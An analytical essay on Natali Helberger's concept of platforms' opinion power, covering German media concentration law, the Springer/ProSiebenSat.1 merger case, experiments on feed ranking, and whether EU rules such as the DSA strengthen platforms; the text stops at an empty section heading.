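# Natali Helberger on the opinion power of platforms

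## Where the idea of opinion power comes from

In *The Political Power of Platforms* (2020), Natali Helberger argues that social media platforms are political actors in their own right because they hold considerable power over how people form opinions. She thinks European rules that make platforms answerable for misinformation and other harmful content can strengthen this power by confirming platforms as governors of online speech. She would rather disperse it through a renewed media concentration law, which stops one owner from gaining too much influence over public opinion.

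Helberger is a legal scholar at the Institute for Information Law (IViR) of the University of Amsterdam. Her thirteen-page commentary in *Digital Journalism* grew out of a keynote she gave at the University of Zurich on 13 November 2018. She developed the argument further in a report for the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities on how different countries regulate social media. In the commentary, she argues from media law and presents no new data, and she concedes that it cannot settle exactly how social media exercise opinion power.

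When Helberger wrote, several European governments were drafting rules for platforms. The European Commission was preparing the EU law on online services that became the Digital Services Act (DSA), which places extra duties on very large platforms. The European Media Freedom Act (EMFA), an EU regulation on media freedom and pluralism, followed in 2024. It includes a test for media mergers, and most of it has applied since August 2025.

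### A term from German broadcasting law

"Opinion power" is a translation of the German *Meinungsmacht*. Helberger takes her definition from the communication scholar Christoph Neuberger, who defines it as the ability of media to influence how individuals and the public form opinions. Because the definition refers to an ability, a broadcaster has opinion power if it could sway people, even if no one can show that it ever has. This suits lawmakers who want to act early, but makes opinion power hard to measure.

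The term gets its legal weight from the German Federal Constitutional Court. In its *Fourth Broadcasting Case*, decided on 4 November 1986, the court reviewed Lower Saxony's 1984 broadcasting act, one of the first state laws to admit private broadcasters alongside public ones. 201 Social Democratic members of parliament wanted the whole act struck down. The court upheld its basic structure but found several provisions unconstitutional. It told the legislature to add safeguards against *vorherrschende Meinungsmacht*, or dominant opinion power, meaning a share of opinion power so large that the constitution obliges the legislature to prevent it.

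The court reasoned that the constitution guarantees broadcasting freedom so that people can form opinions freely, both individually and as a public. Broadcasters carry the opinions of others and also help form opinion, through drama and entertainment as much as through news. Keeping the state out of broadcasting is therefore not enough, because a few private owners could narrow the range of opinions just as well. The legislature has to create what the court called a "positive order", in which existing opinions are expressed as broadly and completely as possible. That aim is media pluralism, which means that many independent sources and viewpoints can reach the public.

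The court did not expect the market to produce pluralism on its own. Frequencies were scarce and television was expensive. According to a view the judges called widespread, advertising could support two or at most three private full-service broadcasters nationwide. The judges also admitted that nobody can define balanced plurality exactly, so they set a minimum standard that supervisors and courts could check. All currents of opinion, including those of minorities, must have a chance to be expressed in private broadcasting, and no single broadcaster may gain a one-sided and highly unequal influence on public opinion.

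The BVerfG held that legislatures must act against concentration in good time because mistakes are particularly hard to reverse. An owner who already dominates public debate can turn it against the politicians who would have to break up the company. The judges saw the danger in mergers between broadcasters and in companies that control several channels from behind the scenes. They feared an equal and perhaps greater danger where a strong publisher also gains power in broadcasting.

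In a lecture printed in Fechner (2007), *Crossmediale Fusionen und Meinungsvielfalt*, the media lawyer Dieter Dörr rejected the objection that the duty has lost its basis now that frequencies are no longer scarce. Dörr, who chaired the German media concentration commission KEK from 2004 to 2007, argued that digitisation had not favoured diversity, since concentration had increased and the largest companies had grown larger. His reply depends on that observation being correct, but it does identify the right test, because the court was concerned with unequal influence, and scarce frequencies were only one of several causes.

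Helberger combines this German doctrine with an argument from the American legal scholar C. Edwin Baker, who compared media power with the vote. Baker wrote that dispersing media power is "simply an egalitarian attribute of a system claiming to be democratic". Few people would give one citizen a million votes because he would use them wisely, and the comparison implies that a media owner's good intentions don't justify concentration either. But the law gives citizens equal votes, whereas audiences choose whom to read and watch, and their choices give some outlets more power than others. Baker's principle is therefore a good argument for capping media power but a weaker one for distributing it equally.

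### How media concentration law works

Theresa Seipp, a colleague of Helberger's in Amsterdam, has developed the idea of opinion power further. Her *Media Concentration Law* (2023) describes the traditional tools. Some European states limit the share of capital or votes that one person may hold in a media company. Some set thresholds for awarding broadcasting licences. Others measure audiences, assuming that influence follows what people watch or read.

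Germany's broadcasting treaties of 1987 and 1991 allowed a company to take part in no more than two channels, as Christine Langenfeld notes in her lectures at Göttingen. Such a cap is easy to check, but it treats a channel that hardly anyone watches the same as a market leader. The German states later replaced it with a model based on audience share. A company may now run as many national television channels as it likes, unless this gives it dominant opinion power.

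Dörr sets out the thresholds that applied in 2006. If a company's channels reached 30 percent of all viewing, averaged over a year, the law presumed that the company had dominant opinion power, though the company could try to rebut this. The same presumption applied from 25 percent if the company also dominated a related media market, or if its influence across all media matched that of a broadcaster with 30 percent. A company could deduct two percentage points for carrying regional programmes and three more for giving airtime to independent third parties. A channel counted towards a company's total if the company held a stake of at least 25 percent in it.

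These limits were generous. Public channels drew more than 40 percent of viewing and counted in the total, so a private group could attract more than half of the private audience before it reached 30 percent of all viewing.

### The Springer and ProSiebenSat.1 case

The newspaper publisher Axel Springer already held about 12 percent of the television group ProSiebenSat.1 when it agreed on 5 August 2005 to buy out the majority shareholder (ProSiebenSat.1, *Commission for determining concentration in the media sector denies clearance*, 2006). Springer's main title was *Bild*, a tabloid with roughly 12 million readers (DW, *German Media Board Rejects Springer's Takeover Plans*, 2006). The purchase needed clearance from KEK, a commission of independent experts, which refused it on 10 January 2006.

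ProSiebenSat.1's channels had 22.06 percent of viewing, below both thresholds. KEK treated the thresholds as guidance on what dominant opinion power looks like and held that it could also arise below them if a company was strong enough elsewhere. It then converted Springer's position in the press into an equivalent share of television, using three criteria from the Constitutional Court's case law: the suggestive force of a medium (television combines text, image and sound), its reach, and how current it is. Springer sold 26 percent of all newspaper copies, and KEK gave newspapers two thirds of the weight of television, so Springer's share counted as about 17 percent.

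The market research firm TNS Infratest (2006), in *Beurteilung der Rechenmethode der KEK zur Bestimmung von Meinungsmacht*, reconstructed the whole calculation:

| Medium | Combined share (%) | Weight | Television equivalent, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 22.06 | 1 | 22 |
| Newspapers | 26 | 2/3 | 17 |
| Television listings magazines | 29 | 1/7 | 4 |
| Other consumer magazines | 8.16 | 1/10 | 1 |
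| Online services | 5.7 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Radio | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Free advertising papers | 7.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 47 |
| Deduction for regional and third-party programmes | | | −5 |
| Total | | | 42 |

The total of 42 is far above 30, and most of the excess comes from newspapers, which KEK gave a weight of two thirds. TNS Infratest could find no derivation for that weight. The firm suggested weighting media by the time people spend on them, which in 2005 was 220 minutes a day for television and 28 for newspapers. Newspapers would then count for about an eighth as much as television. Changing only this weight in KEK's table lowers the total to about 28, just under 30.

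TNS Infratest also objected to adding the shares together, because 42 percent for Springer and ProSiebenSat.1 plus 77.94 percent for all other television channels comes to nearly 120 percent. The objection is weaker than it looks, since KEK's figure was an equivalent and not a share of a single market, but it does expose a problem with the threshold. The states had set the 30 percent limit for television alone, so adding press and online shares brings other large companies closer to it too. Using the same method, TNS Infratest calculated 37 percent for Bertelsmann, which owns the rival RTL group and whose press interests KEK had not considered especially weighty.

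Both sides had been involved in the case. The Bavarian media regulator had commissioned the opinion from TNS Infratest, and by Dörr's account the regulator's president had declared the takeover unobjectionable on the day of the application. Dörr had chaired KEK when it refused the takeover. He denied that KEK had applied a formula or simply added up shares. He argued that comparing newspapers with television requires judgment, and that the states had therefore given the task to independent experts with some discretion.

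Springer gave up the takeover but asked a court to declare that the refusal had been unlawful. On 15 February 2012, the Bavarian Administrative Court agreed with the company. Yliniva-Hoffmann (2012) reports in *BayVGH Upholds Axel Springer AG Complaint about P7S1 Takeover* that the judges found KEK had exceeded its powers in several ways. They held that KEK should not have counted the other media, because the television share was only 22.06 percent and no special circumstances justified an exception.

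The Federal Administrative Court confirmed the result on 29 January 2014. According to Raab (2014), in *Federal Administrative Court Finds Axel Springer's Takeover of ProSiebenSat.1 Acceptable*, the judges reasoned that the further a broadcaster's share falls below 25 percent, the less other media can make up for it. Dörr had made much the same argument in his lecture. KEK and the court differed largely on when to subtract the five points for regional and third-party programmes. KEK subtracted them from the final sum of 47, whereas the court first took them off the television share, which left about 17 percent, too far below the threshold for Springer's newspapers to matter.

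The ruling affected more companies than Springer. At *Vielfaltsicherung am Ende*, a 2014 discussion event at the University of Mainz, the Mainz Media Forum pointed out that the prior deduction, combined with a floor that the court normally set at 20 percent, would now let a company with less than 25 percent of actual viewing escape control in all but exceptional cases. KEK wrote in its 2016/17 annual report that none of the large German television companies had reached the threshold since the ruling, and that even a merger of Amazon or Netflix with ProSiebenSat.1 could go ahead without its scrutiny. According to *Rechtliche Bestandsaufnahme*, a legal survey by Media Ownership Monitor (MOM) Deutschland, the treaty now in force still presumes dominant opinion power at 30 percent of television viewing.

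None of this overturned the 1986 judgment. The administrative judges were interpreting the treaty through which the states had tried to carry out their constitutional duty. Dörr thought the constitution required a wider reading of that treaty, but his view did not prevail. Evidently, a legislature can have a duty to prevent dominant opinion power and still pass a law that rarely applies to it.

### Opinion power and market power

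A second authority, Germany's Bundeskartellamt, examined the same merger for its effect on market power, which is the ability to set prices or other terms without much fear of competitors. In *Merger of Axel Springer and Pro7/Sat.1 considered problematic under competition law* (2005), the competition authority said it expected too much market power in three markets: television advertising, newspapers sold over the counter, and national newspaper advertising. It prohibited the merger in January 2006. The Federal Supreme Court upheld that ban on 8 June 2010, as Yliniva-Hoffmann (2010) reports in *BGH Confirms Ban on Merger between Springer and ProSiebenSat1*. The other authority's refusal, on grounds of opinion power, did not hold up in court.

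Market power and opinion power do not always go together. A company that controls the trade in cement has market power but no particular influence on what people think. Germany's public broadcasters are close to the opposite case. They draw over 40 percent of television viewing but are funded mainly by licence fees, so their share of the advertising market is far smaller than their share of the audience. TNS Infratest observed that the German states chose to measure viewing time because they wanted to capture influence on opinion rather than economic strength.

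The Constitutional Court had already noticed in 1986 that competition law did not apply to a publisher that started its own broadcasting channel, although this was the combination the judges feared most. Helberger likewise argues from the history of media policy that competition law can deal with opinion power only to a limited degree, and that the main instrument against it is media concentration law.

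## What opinion power means when platforms hold it

Media concentration law developed around companies that make programmes or print newspapers, but a social media platform mostly ranks what other people post. When Helberger wrote, European governments still treated the users as the speakers and the platform as their intermediary. She therefore had to explain how a company can have power over opinions without expressing any of its own.

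### Opinion power without a speaker

Helberger holds that opinion power does not require an active speaker. She cites the media scholar Martin Moore, who warned in 2016 that large information intermediaries can gain "a political power comparable to that of a broadcaster". But Moore was writing about companies that use their command of attention to promote their own views and services. Those companies are speaking, so his warning supports the comparison with broadcasters better than it supports Helberger's claim that a silent company can have opinion power.

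Helberger explains that an editor's opinion power traditionally comes from choosing stories, setting an agenda and reaching an audience. A platform also reaches an audience, but its algorithms choose what to show, using data about each user. She sees the main difference in this knowledge about users and in the tools to direct their attention and persuade them. A platform can compose a different front page for every user, while a newspaper gives all its readers the same one. The order of posts can affect what people learn about an election even if nobody at the company holds a view on it.

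Reviglio, Bleyer-Simon and Verza (2025), in *Governing Social Media's Opinion Power*, divide this power into four parts. A platform's design makes some kinds of behaviour easier than others, its terms of service set what users may post, its moderators and software enforce those terms, and its recommender systems determine what people see. The researchers add that most users come across political news by chance rather than by looking for it, which gives the platform a good deal of control over how much politics reaches them.

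Helberger prefers "opinion power" to a more common term, the sociologist Manuel Castells's "communication power". Castells describes how people gain power by controlling who belongs to a network, by dominating others within it, or by building and reprogramming it. Helberger finds this useful for describing how media influence opinion, and she accepts that communication power can involve political power. But she chooses "opinion power" because the German term comes with a commitment to pluralism and democracy. Saying that a company has dominant opinion power implies that the German legislature has a duty to act, which saying that it has communication power does not.

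Helberger writes that opinion power "is political power", not just an influence on politics. This is partly a matter of definition. The term includes a norm that explains why large concentrations of opinion power would be a problem, but whether platforms have such concentrations is a question of fact.

### Selling influence, using it and creating dependence

A platform can profit from opinion power without any political aims of its own. Helberger notes that platforms often sell their persuasive power to the highest bidder, whether an advertiser, a government or a political party. The buyer supplies the message and the platform finds the people who are likely to respond.

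Helberger worries more about companies that mobilise users for their own causes. Google tried to activate its users against new copyright laws and campaigned for marriage equality, while Uber and Airbnb got their customers to protest against laws that would regulate them. All these companies campaigned openly, so one could also call this large-scale lobbying. Uber and Airbnb are also weak examples because they sell rides and lodging and do not organise public debate. If their campaigns count, any company with millions of customers has opinion power. Google fits the concept better because it also ranks what people find when they look up the law in question.

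A hidden campaign would be harder to answer than an open one. Facebook has at least shown that it can nudge citizens to vote. Reviglio and colleagues point to an experiment on 61 million people, published in 2012.

Helberger adds to the theory the idea of systemic opinion power, the power to influence other players in a democracy by making them dependent. News media need platforms to reach their audiences and, increasingly, for data, technology and funding. Parties need them to campaign, and governments need them to talk to citizens. Helberger observes that in the Netherlands, Facebook, Twitter, WhatsApp and Instagram have become more prominent than older ways of contacting the government.

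A platform can have systemic opinion power without changing any reader's mind. A newspaper that relies on the platform for its audience may hesitate to investigate it, and the public then loses a watchdog. Helberger presents this as a risk and names no newspaper that held back a story.

### Citizens, newsrooms and the media ecosystem

Helberger developed the idea with Seipp and two other Amsterdam colleagues, Claes de Vreese and Jef Ausloos. In *Dealing with opinion power in the platform world* (2023), they argue that opinion power is shifting from news media to platforms at three levels.

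At the level of the individual citizen, platforms influence which news people see. For example, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recorded what American users of X, formerly Twitter, saw in 2023. News organisations supplied 27 percent of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11 percent in the algorithmic feed.

At the newsroom level, platforms gain influence inside news organisations. Seipp's dissertation, *Media concentration 2.0*, gives the example of platforms supplying technology and digital infrastructure, which can affect editorial independence. If a newspaper uses a platform's software to select articles for its readers, some of the platform's design choices become part of the newspaper's editing.

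Systemic opinion power operates at the level of the media ecosystem. A platform can disrupt a publisher's whole business by changing a ranking formula. The media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen told Hendrix (2022), on *The Sunday Show*, that this happened to Demand Media after Google updated its search algorithm and to Upworthy after Facebook changed its news feed.

Distinguishing the levels is useful because a remedy at one may have no effect at another. For example, a user who switches off personalised ranking still reads newspapers that depend on the platform.

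The same four researchers later looked more closely at dependence in *Between the cracks* (Seipp, Helberger and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes infrastructural from relational power. Platforms have infrastructural power because they own and run the technical systems that news media rely on. They have relational power because they stand between publishers and audiences and know far more about both than a publisher does, which gives them an advantage in negotiations. A publisher that builds its own software escapes some infrastructural power but may still need the platform to find readers.

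Artificial intelligence adds to platforms' infrastructural opinion power. News organisations now use AI for research, production and distribution, and many get it from the companies that already control their access to readers. *Generative AI and Democracy* (Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Council of Europe, cites a survey in which about 90 percent of editors and news executives said generative AI was fully or somewhat transforming newsrooms. Seipp and colleagues warn of "infrastructural capture", in which an institution can no longer work without resources from the organisations it is supposed to watch. Small and local newsrooms are most at risk because they cannot afford to develop their own tools.

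Chatbots and AI search engines also change Helberger's argument about speakers, because they compose answers rather than showing what others have written, as a feed does. *KI im Mediensektor* (2026) cites an expert opinion for the German media authorities in which Dirk Lewandowski classed the results of AI search as the service's own content. On that view the company is an active speaker, and one can show that it can have opinion power without relying on Moore.

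Dragomir (2026), in *Who Owns the Answer*, points out that researchers built their tools for assessing pluralism around owners, outlets, audiences and editorial lines, and that automated answers do not fit these categories. KEK has also taken up the subject, titling its eighth report "Social Media, AI & Co" (Schmitz-Berndt, 2025, *KEK media concentration report documents new threats to diversity of opinion*).

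There is less evidence on how large the problem is. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that a small but growing share of people get news from chatbots. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) reports no known earlier work on how AI systems affect media concentration.

### Facebook as a government

Helberger opens her commentary by asking what would follow if Facebook were a government. Facebook expected to have 2.6 billion users in 2020, more than any nation has citizens. Its terms of use and community guidelines work like laws, though no parliament passed them. On the platform, they can occasionally override national law.

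Facebook resembles a government in that it makes rules for billions of people, who cannot vote its managers out. But they can leave or use a rival alongside it, and Facebook cannot tax or imprison them. States can also pass laws that bind Facebook. Helberger accepts the difference when she writes that Facebook is not a government "yet".

A larger problem is that making rules and shaping opinions are different powers. The moderator of a small forum may enforce strict rules but influence hardly anyone, while a newspaper owner may influence millions without making any rules for readers. The thought experiment is therefore a good reason to hold Facebook accountable as a rule-maker, but it does not show that Facebook shapes what people think.

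Helberger would object to a platform's power even if the platform never used it for political ends, because she holds that the "sheer possibility" of abuse is itself a threat to democracy. This fits Neuberger's definition and the Constitutional Court's call for early action. There is also a practical reason for this view, which is that a promise of neutrality lasts only as long as the owner wants to keep it, and owners change. For example, Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and publicly endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024.

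A platform can't avoid having some influence, because it has to put posts in some order. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study which found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, long before Musk took over, favoured right-wing content. An algorithm may bias a feed even if nobody at the company intends it to.

Still, an argument from the mere possibility of abuse would also apply to every large broadcaster, and democracies have lived with large broadcasters for decades. German law sets the threshold at dominant opinion power, but Helberger's commentary gives none for platforms. Without one, her point justifies safeguards but does not establish how strict they should be. That depends on how much a platform could change and whether anyone would notice in time to undo it.

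### How much ranking changes political opinions

Platforms may have less influence over opinions than Helberger assumes. Much of the evidence for this comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 American election.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random selection of consenting users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. But there was no significant change in their political knowledge or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

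Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. They cut what one group saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Politics made up only about 7 percent of what the typical user saw, which may partly explain the result.

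Meta was involved in this research. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Meta also changed its ordinary feed while the experiments were running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 emergency changes that Guess and colleagues had not reported. In a separate dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent in this period. The changes therefore probably explain much of the algorithmic feed's apparent advantage over the chronological one. They also show that Meta could change what news a whole country saw during an election without telling the public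 exactly what it had done or when.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues assigned 4,965 active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks, without the platform's cooperation. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance and affective polarisation did not change.

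Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which may explain why the Meta studies found so little effect. People who saw the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues argue that users keep following such accounts after they leave that feed. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off would miss this earlier influence.

The result calls for caution because only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that feed may differ from other users in ways that surveys do not record. It also comes from one platform under one owner. It does not flatly contradict the Facebook studies, because Nyhan and colleagues could not have ruled out an effect slightly smaller than the one on X.

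In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to intercept X's "For You" feed and move hostile political posts up or down. After ten days, this had shifted affective polarisation by 2.1 degrees on a 100-point scale.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 users over six months around the 2024 election. Their five alternative rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by an average of 0.03 standard deviations. On the 100-point scale, the reduction was about 1.5 degrees, which is how much American polarisation has typically risen in two and a half years. The rankings had no detectable effect on news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

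The experiments show that ranking can change political attitudes, though usually by a small amount and not on every measure. This is enough to count as opinion power in Neuberger's sense. A small shift can also matter when one company causes it among tens of millions of voters, and Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted their rankings. But Helberger writes of "immense power", and these results don't support that description of platforms' influence on individual citizens. Her case is stronger for the media ecosystem, where a platform's power comes from dependence on it rather than persuasion.

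### Publishers who choose to take part

That stronger case also faces an objection. *The Power of Platforms*, by Nielsen and Sarah Anne Ganter, argues that platforms are powerful because others join them, and that publishers join because platforms help them do things they want to do. Nielsen told Hendrix that publishers are aware of the risks but judge the benefits to be greater. When Facebook launched new video products during a public quarrel with publishers, it easily found partners, including some of its critics, and often paid them nothing. Other publishers have refused to take part. After 2009, *The Times* of London kept its articles out of Google's search results for quite a long time. If publishers knowingly choose to depend on platforms, it seems one-sided to say that platforms make them dependent.

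Nielsen and Ganter supply much of the reply themselves. They think choices turn into structures over time and limit later choices. One chief executive told them that if he had a problem with Facebook he would call Mark Zuckerberg, but most publishers, even very large ones, have no such access. Seipp and colleagues quote the book's finding that even large, digitally advanced news organisations feel they have "very little leverage" with platforms. Leaving also hurt *The Times*, because Google supplied a large share of the visitors to news sites.

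Consent between companies would not resolve concerns about opinion power. Springer and the owners of ProSiebenSat.1 both wanted their deal, but KEK examined it because the public, which had no part in the negotiations, had an interest in pluralism.

The objection corrects Helberger's picture in one respect, since publishers vary greatly in how much they depend on platforms. Some build up subscribers on their own sites and could do without a given platform, while others have businesses that rely on the reach it provides. How much publishers would lose by leaving a platform is therefore a better sign of systemic opinion power than how many publishers use it.

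## Whether misinformation rules strengthen the platforms they govern

Helberger's most contentious claim is that the rules European governments had passed or planned by 2020 could add to the platforms' opinion power.

### The proposals of 2020

Germany acted first with its Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, which took effect in October 2017 and applied to social networks with more than two million users. According to *SoK: Content Moderation in Social Media* (2022), networks had to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours and other illegal posts within seven days, or risk a fine of up to 50 million euros. The deadlines started when someone complained. Helberger thinks the law added little of substance to existing duties and mattered mainly for its procedures and fines.

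France passed a law against the manipulation of information in December 2018. Parties, candidates and other interested people can ask a judge to stop the spread of a factually inaccurate or misleading claim. The claim must be likely to distort an upcoming vote, and someone must be spreading it deliberately, artificially or automatically, and on a massive scale. The law also requires platforms to act against false information. A second law, adopted in May 2020, gave platforms as little as one hour to remove some kinds of content. France's Constitutional Council struck down most of it that June.

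The British government's Online Harms White Paper of April 2019 proposed a duty of care for platforms and a new regulator to enforce it. It covered terrorist content, copyright infringement, misinformation and cyberbullying, among other things, and led to the Online Safety Act of 2023. When Helberger criticised the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission had announced it but had not yet published a draft, which came in December 2020.

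### The argument in steps

One can set out Helberger's reasoning as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Platforms hold opinion power.
2. The new rules make platforms the judges of what their users may say.
3. Judging speech is itself a form of opinion power.
4. The rules do not limit how platforms use this power for their own ends, and they do not build countervailing power, meaning institutions strong and independent enough to check a platform.
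5. The rules therefore reinforce the platforms' opinion power.

Helberger observes that the laws target users. Social media gave ordinary people a public voice, and some use it for hate speech or false claims. Governments ask platforms to rein in these users, which leaves the platforms' own influence untouched. Helberger also draws on the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who describes governments and platforms as increasingly sharing the work of governing. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, platforms had a prominent role in separating reliable from unreliable information.

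The first premise is better supported for dependent media than for individual voters, and the others need closer examination.

### Platforms judged speech before the law required it

*Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) recounts that governments at first left content moderation to the companies. Laws such as the DSA came later. Platforms also have power over moderation where no such law exists. On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. No law had required Meta to run the programme or to end it.

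Meta also moderated less in Europe, where the DSA already applied. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish publication, cites a finding by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar that Meta cut content moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74 percent during 2025. The figure does not show whether users saw more harmful posts or only lost fewer harmless ones. But it suggests that the DSA left Meta a great deal of freedom to decide how much to moderate.

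These events suggest that platforms had power over speech before they were regulated. Helberger claims only that the rules "formalize" this existing role. Germany's NetzDG did so by making companies decide, by a deadline, whether posts were illegal under German law. Companies could be fined for leaving illegal posts up but faced no comparable penalty for removing lawful ones. The French Constitutional Council objected to the 2020 law partly because it gave platforms a similar incentive to remove too much.

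Helberger goes too far, though, when she writes that all the initiatives "with no exception" formalise platforms as governors of speech. The French procedure for election periods leaves the decision to a judge.

Her description fits misinformation better than illegal content. Many false claims are lawful, so no statute requires platforms to remove them. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that the DSA's definition of content moderation includes enforcing a platform's own terms. If someone posts a lawful falsehood about a vaccine, the platform's terms determine whether it stays up.

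Platforms seem to be the only ones who could make most of these decisions. TikTok alone reported 112 million removals for the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Courts could not hear even a small fraction of such cases in advance, so they and other outside bodies can realistically only review what a platform has already done.

Direct state control would be faster, but it has its own dangers. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that France's highest administrative court overturned the prime minister's ban on TikTok in New Caledonia as a disproportionate restriction on freedom of expression. Governments also have an interest in silencing their critics. Helberger does not propose state control, but these dangers limit the available remedies. A law listing the false claims that platforms must delete would transfer discretion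 from the companies to whoever wrote the list.

### When judging speech gives opinion power

A platform that deletes a death threat because criminal law forbids it gains hardly any influence over public opinion. It gains more when it has a real choice and that choice affects public debate. In 2021, for instance, Facebook and Instagram removed a post by the German public television programme *Monitor* about the terrorist attack in Hanau. The platforms relied on their own community standards and gave *Monitor* no further information, according to a brochure by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters. Pitz (2026) cites the brochure in *Ein Privileg, das kaum ankommt*, a report for the news site netzpolitik.org.

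A platform gains more opinion power from judging speech when it has more discretion. A law can require a platform to make more decisions and still reduce its power if the law also narrows the permitted grounds for those decisions and lets others correct mistakes.

### What the DSA added

In 2020, Helberger had good reason to say that the proposals did little to limit platforms' own use of their power. The DSA as adopted does more, because platforms must tell users why they have removed a post, restricted its reach or suspended an account, as *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) describes. The Commission keeps a database of these explanations, which *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) uses to audit what platforms report about themselves.

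Users can complain to the platform and then go to an outside body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe (2026), also takes disputes about warning screens and demoted posts, but not about hacked accounts or copyright. Its decisions do not bind the platform.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. Each year they must assess whether their services endanger elections, public debate or fundamental rights, and then reduce the risks they find. They must pay for an independent audit and give researchers access to data. They must also let users opt out of personalised recommendations, a right that the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) counts among the central parts of the DSA.

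The risk assessment comes closest to regulating a platform's own opinion power. The 2020 draft already covered risks from the functioning of a service, though *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) quotes a passage that is mainly about outsiders manipulating the service. The final law expressly includes the design of recommender systems, and the Commission has since opened an investigation into X's recommender systems. A platform that favours one party in its ranking could therefore be held accountable, although the company itself writes the first assessment and chooses the remedy.

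Enforcement has been slow, and an election campaign is over long before a case like the one against TikTok ends. The Commission opened proceedings against the company in February 2024 and reached preliminary findings on its advertising repository in May 2025. It later accepted binding commitments that gave TikTok up to another 12 months to implement them, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*.

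Transparency has also been uneven. In October 2025, the Commission took the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok gave researchers too little access to data (Bellissens, 2025, *European Commission accuses Meta and TikTok*). INACH found in its *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* that X's report did not meaningfully connect complaints about illegal hate speech with the number of posts removed. Platforms first had to use uniform templates in February 2026, which should at least make their reports easier to compare, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

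The DSA gives the Commission real power over platforms by letting it fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover, but the law has done less for independent media and other public-interest groups. *Shared responsibility, unequal power* (Papaevangelou, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), which Helberger co-wrote, argues that when the EU shares governance among many stakeholders, it often ignores how unequal their resources are, and that this favours industry and technical experts over groups that represent the public interest.

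Whether the rules strengthen platforms depends on what they are compared with. The DSA narrows platforms' discretion, because without it they could moderate without giving reasons or facing outside review. But platforms would be less central than they are now if lawmakers had instead built up strong independent media or let outside bodies make binding decisions.

Helberger mostly has this second comparison in mind, but her claim that the rules "reinforce" opinion power suggests the first. To support that, she would have to show that platforms have more opinion power than they would without regulation, and she offers no such evidence. Rules can protect large companies by burdening smaller rivals, but the NetzDG exempted small networks and the DSA reserves its heaviest duties for the largest platforms.

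### The gaps Helberger identified

Helberger listed several matters that the 2020 proposals neglected. EU law now addresses each of them to some extent:

| Missing in 2020 | EU rules now | What platforms still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Openness about who sees which political message | Advertising repositories under the DSA and a regulation on political advertising | Whether to sell political advertising at all |
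| Openness about the goals of algorithms | DSA duties to disclose the main ranking criteria and, for very large platforms, to offer a feed without profiling | Which goals their ranking serves |
| Limits on using algorithms and data for a platform's own political ends | DSA duty to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate | The first assessment and the choice of remedy |
| Attention to platforms that commission content | The EMFA can treat a platform as a media provider for the parts it edits | What to commission |
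| Safeguards for media that depend on platforms | Article 18 EMFA | Whether content stays up |

None of these rules expressly forbids a platform to promote its owner's political cause.

The regulation on political advertising, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, has applied in full since October 2025. Political ads must carry a label showing who paid for them and whether the sponsor targeted them at particular groups. Online, advertisers may use personal data for targeting only if the person supplied the data and expressly agreed to this use. They may not use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or political opinions, to profile people.

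In response, Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop running political ads in the EU. Meta followed in July 2025 and extended its ban to ads on social issues. Both companies blamed the regulation, which they considered too difficult to apply.

When Google and Meta stopped selling political ads, they ended a practice Helberger had criticised, the sale of persuasive power to parties. But their exit also made parties more dependent on unpaid posts, whose reach the platform's algorithm determines. A new party with few followers probably loses most. Google and Meta also have to decide what counts as political to enforce their bans, for instance when a charity wants to advertise a climate campaign. A newspaper may refuse political ads too, but parties can usually find another newspaper. The episode supports Helberger's point about dependence, even though the regulation limited what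 platforms could do.

### The media privilege as a hard case

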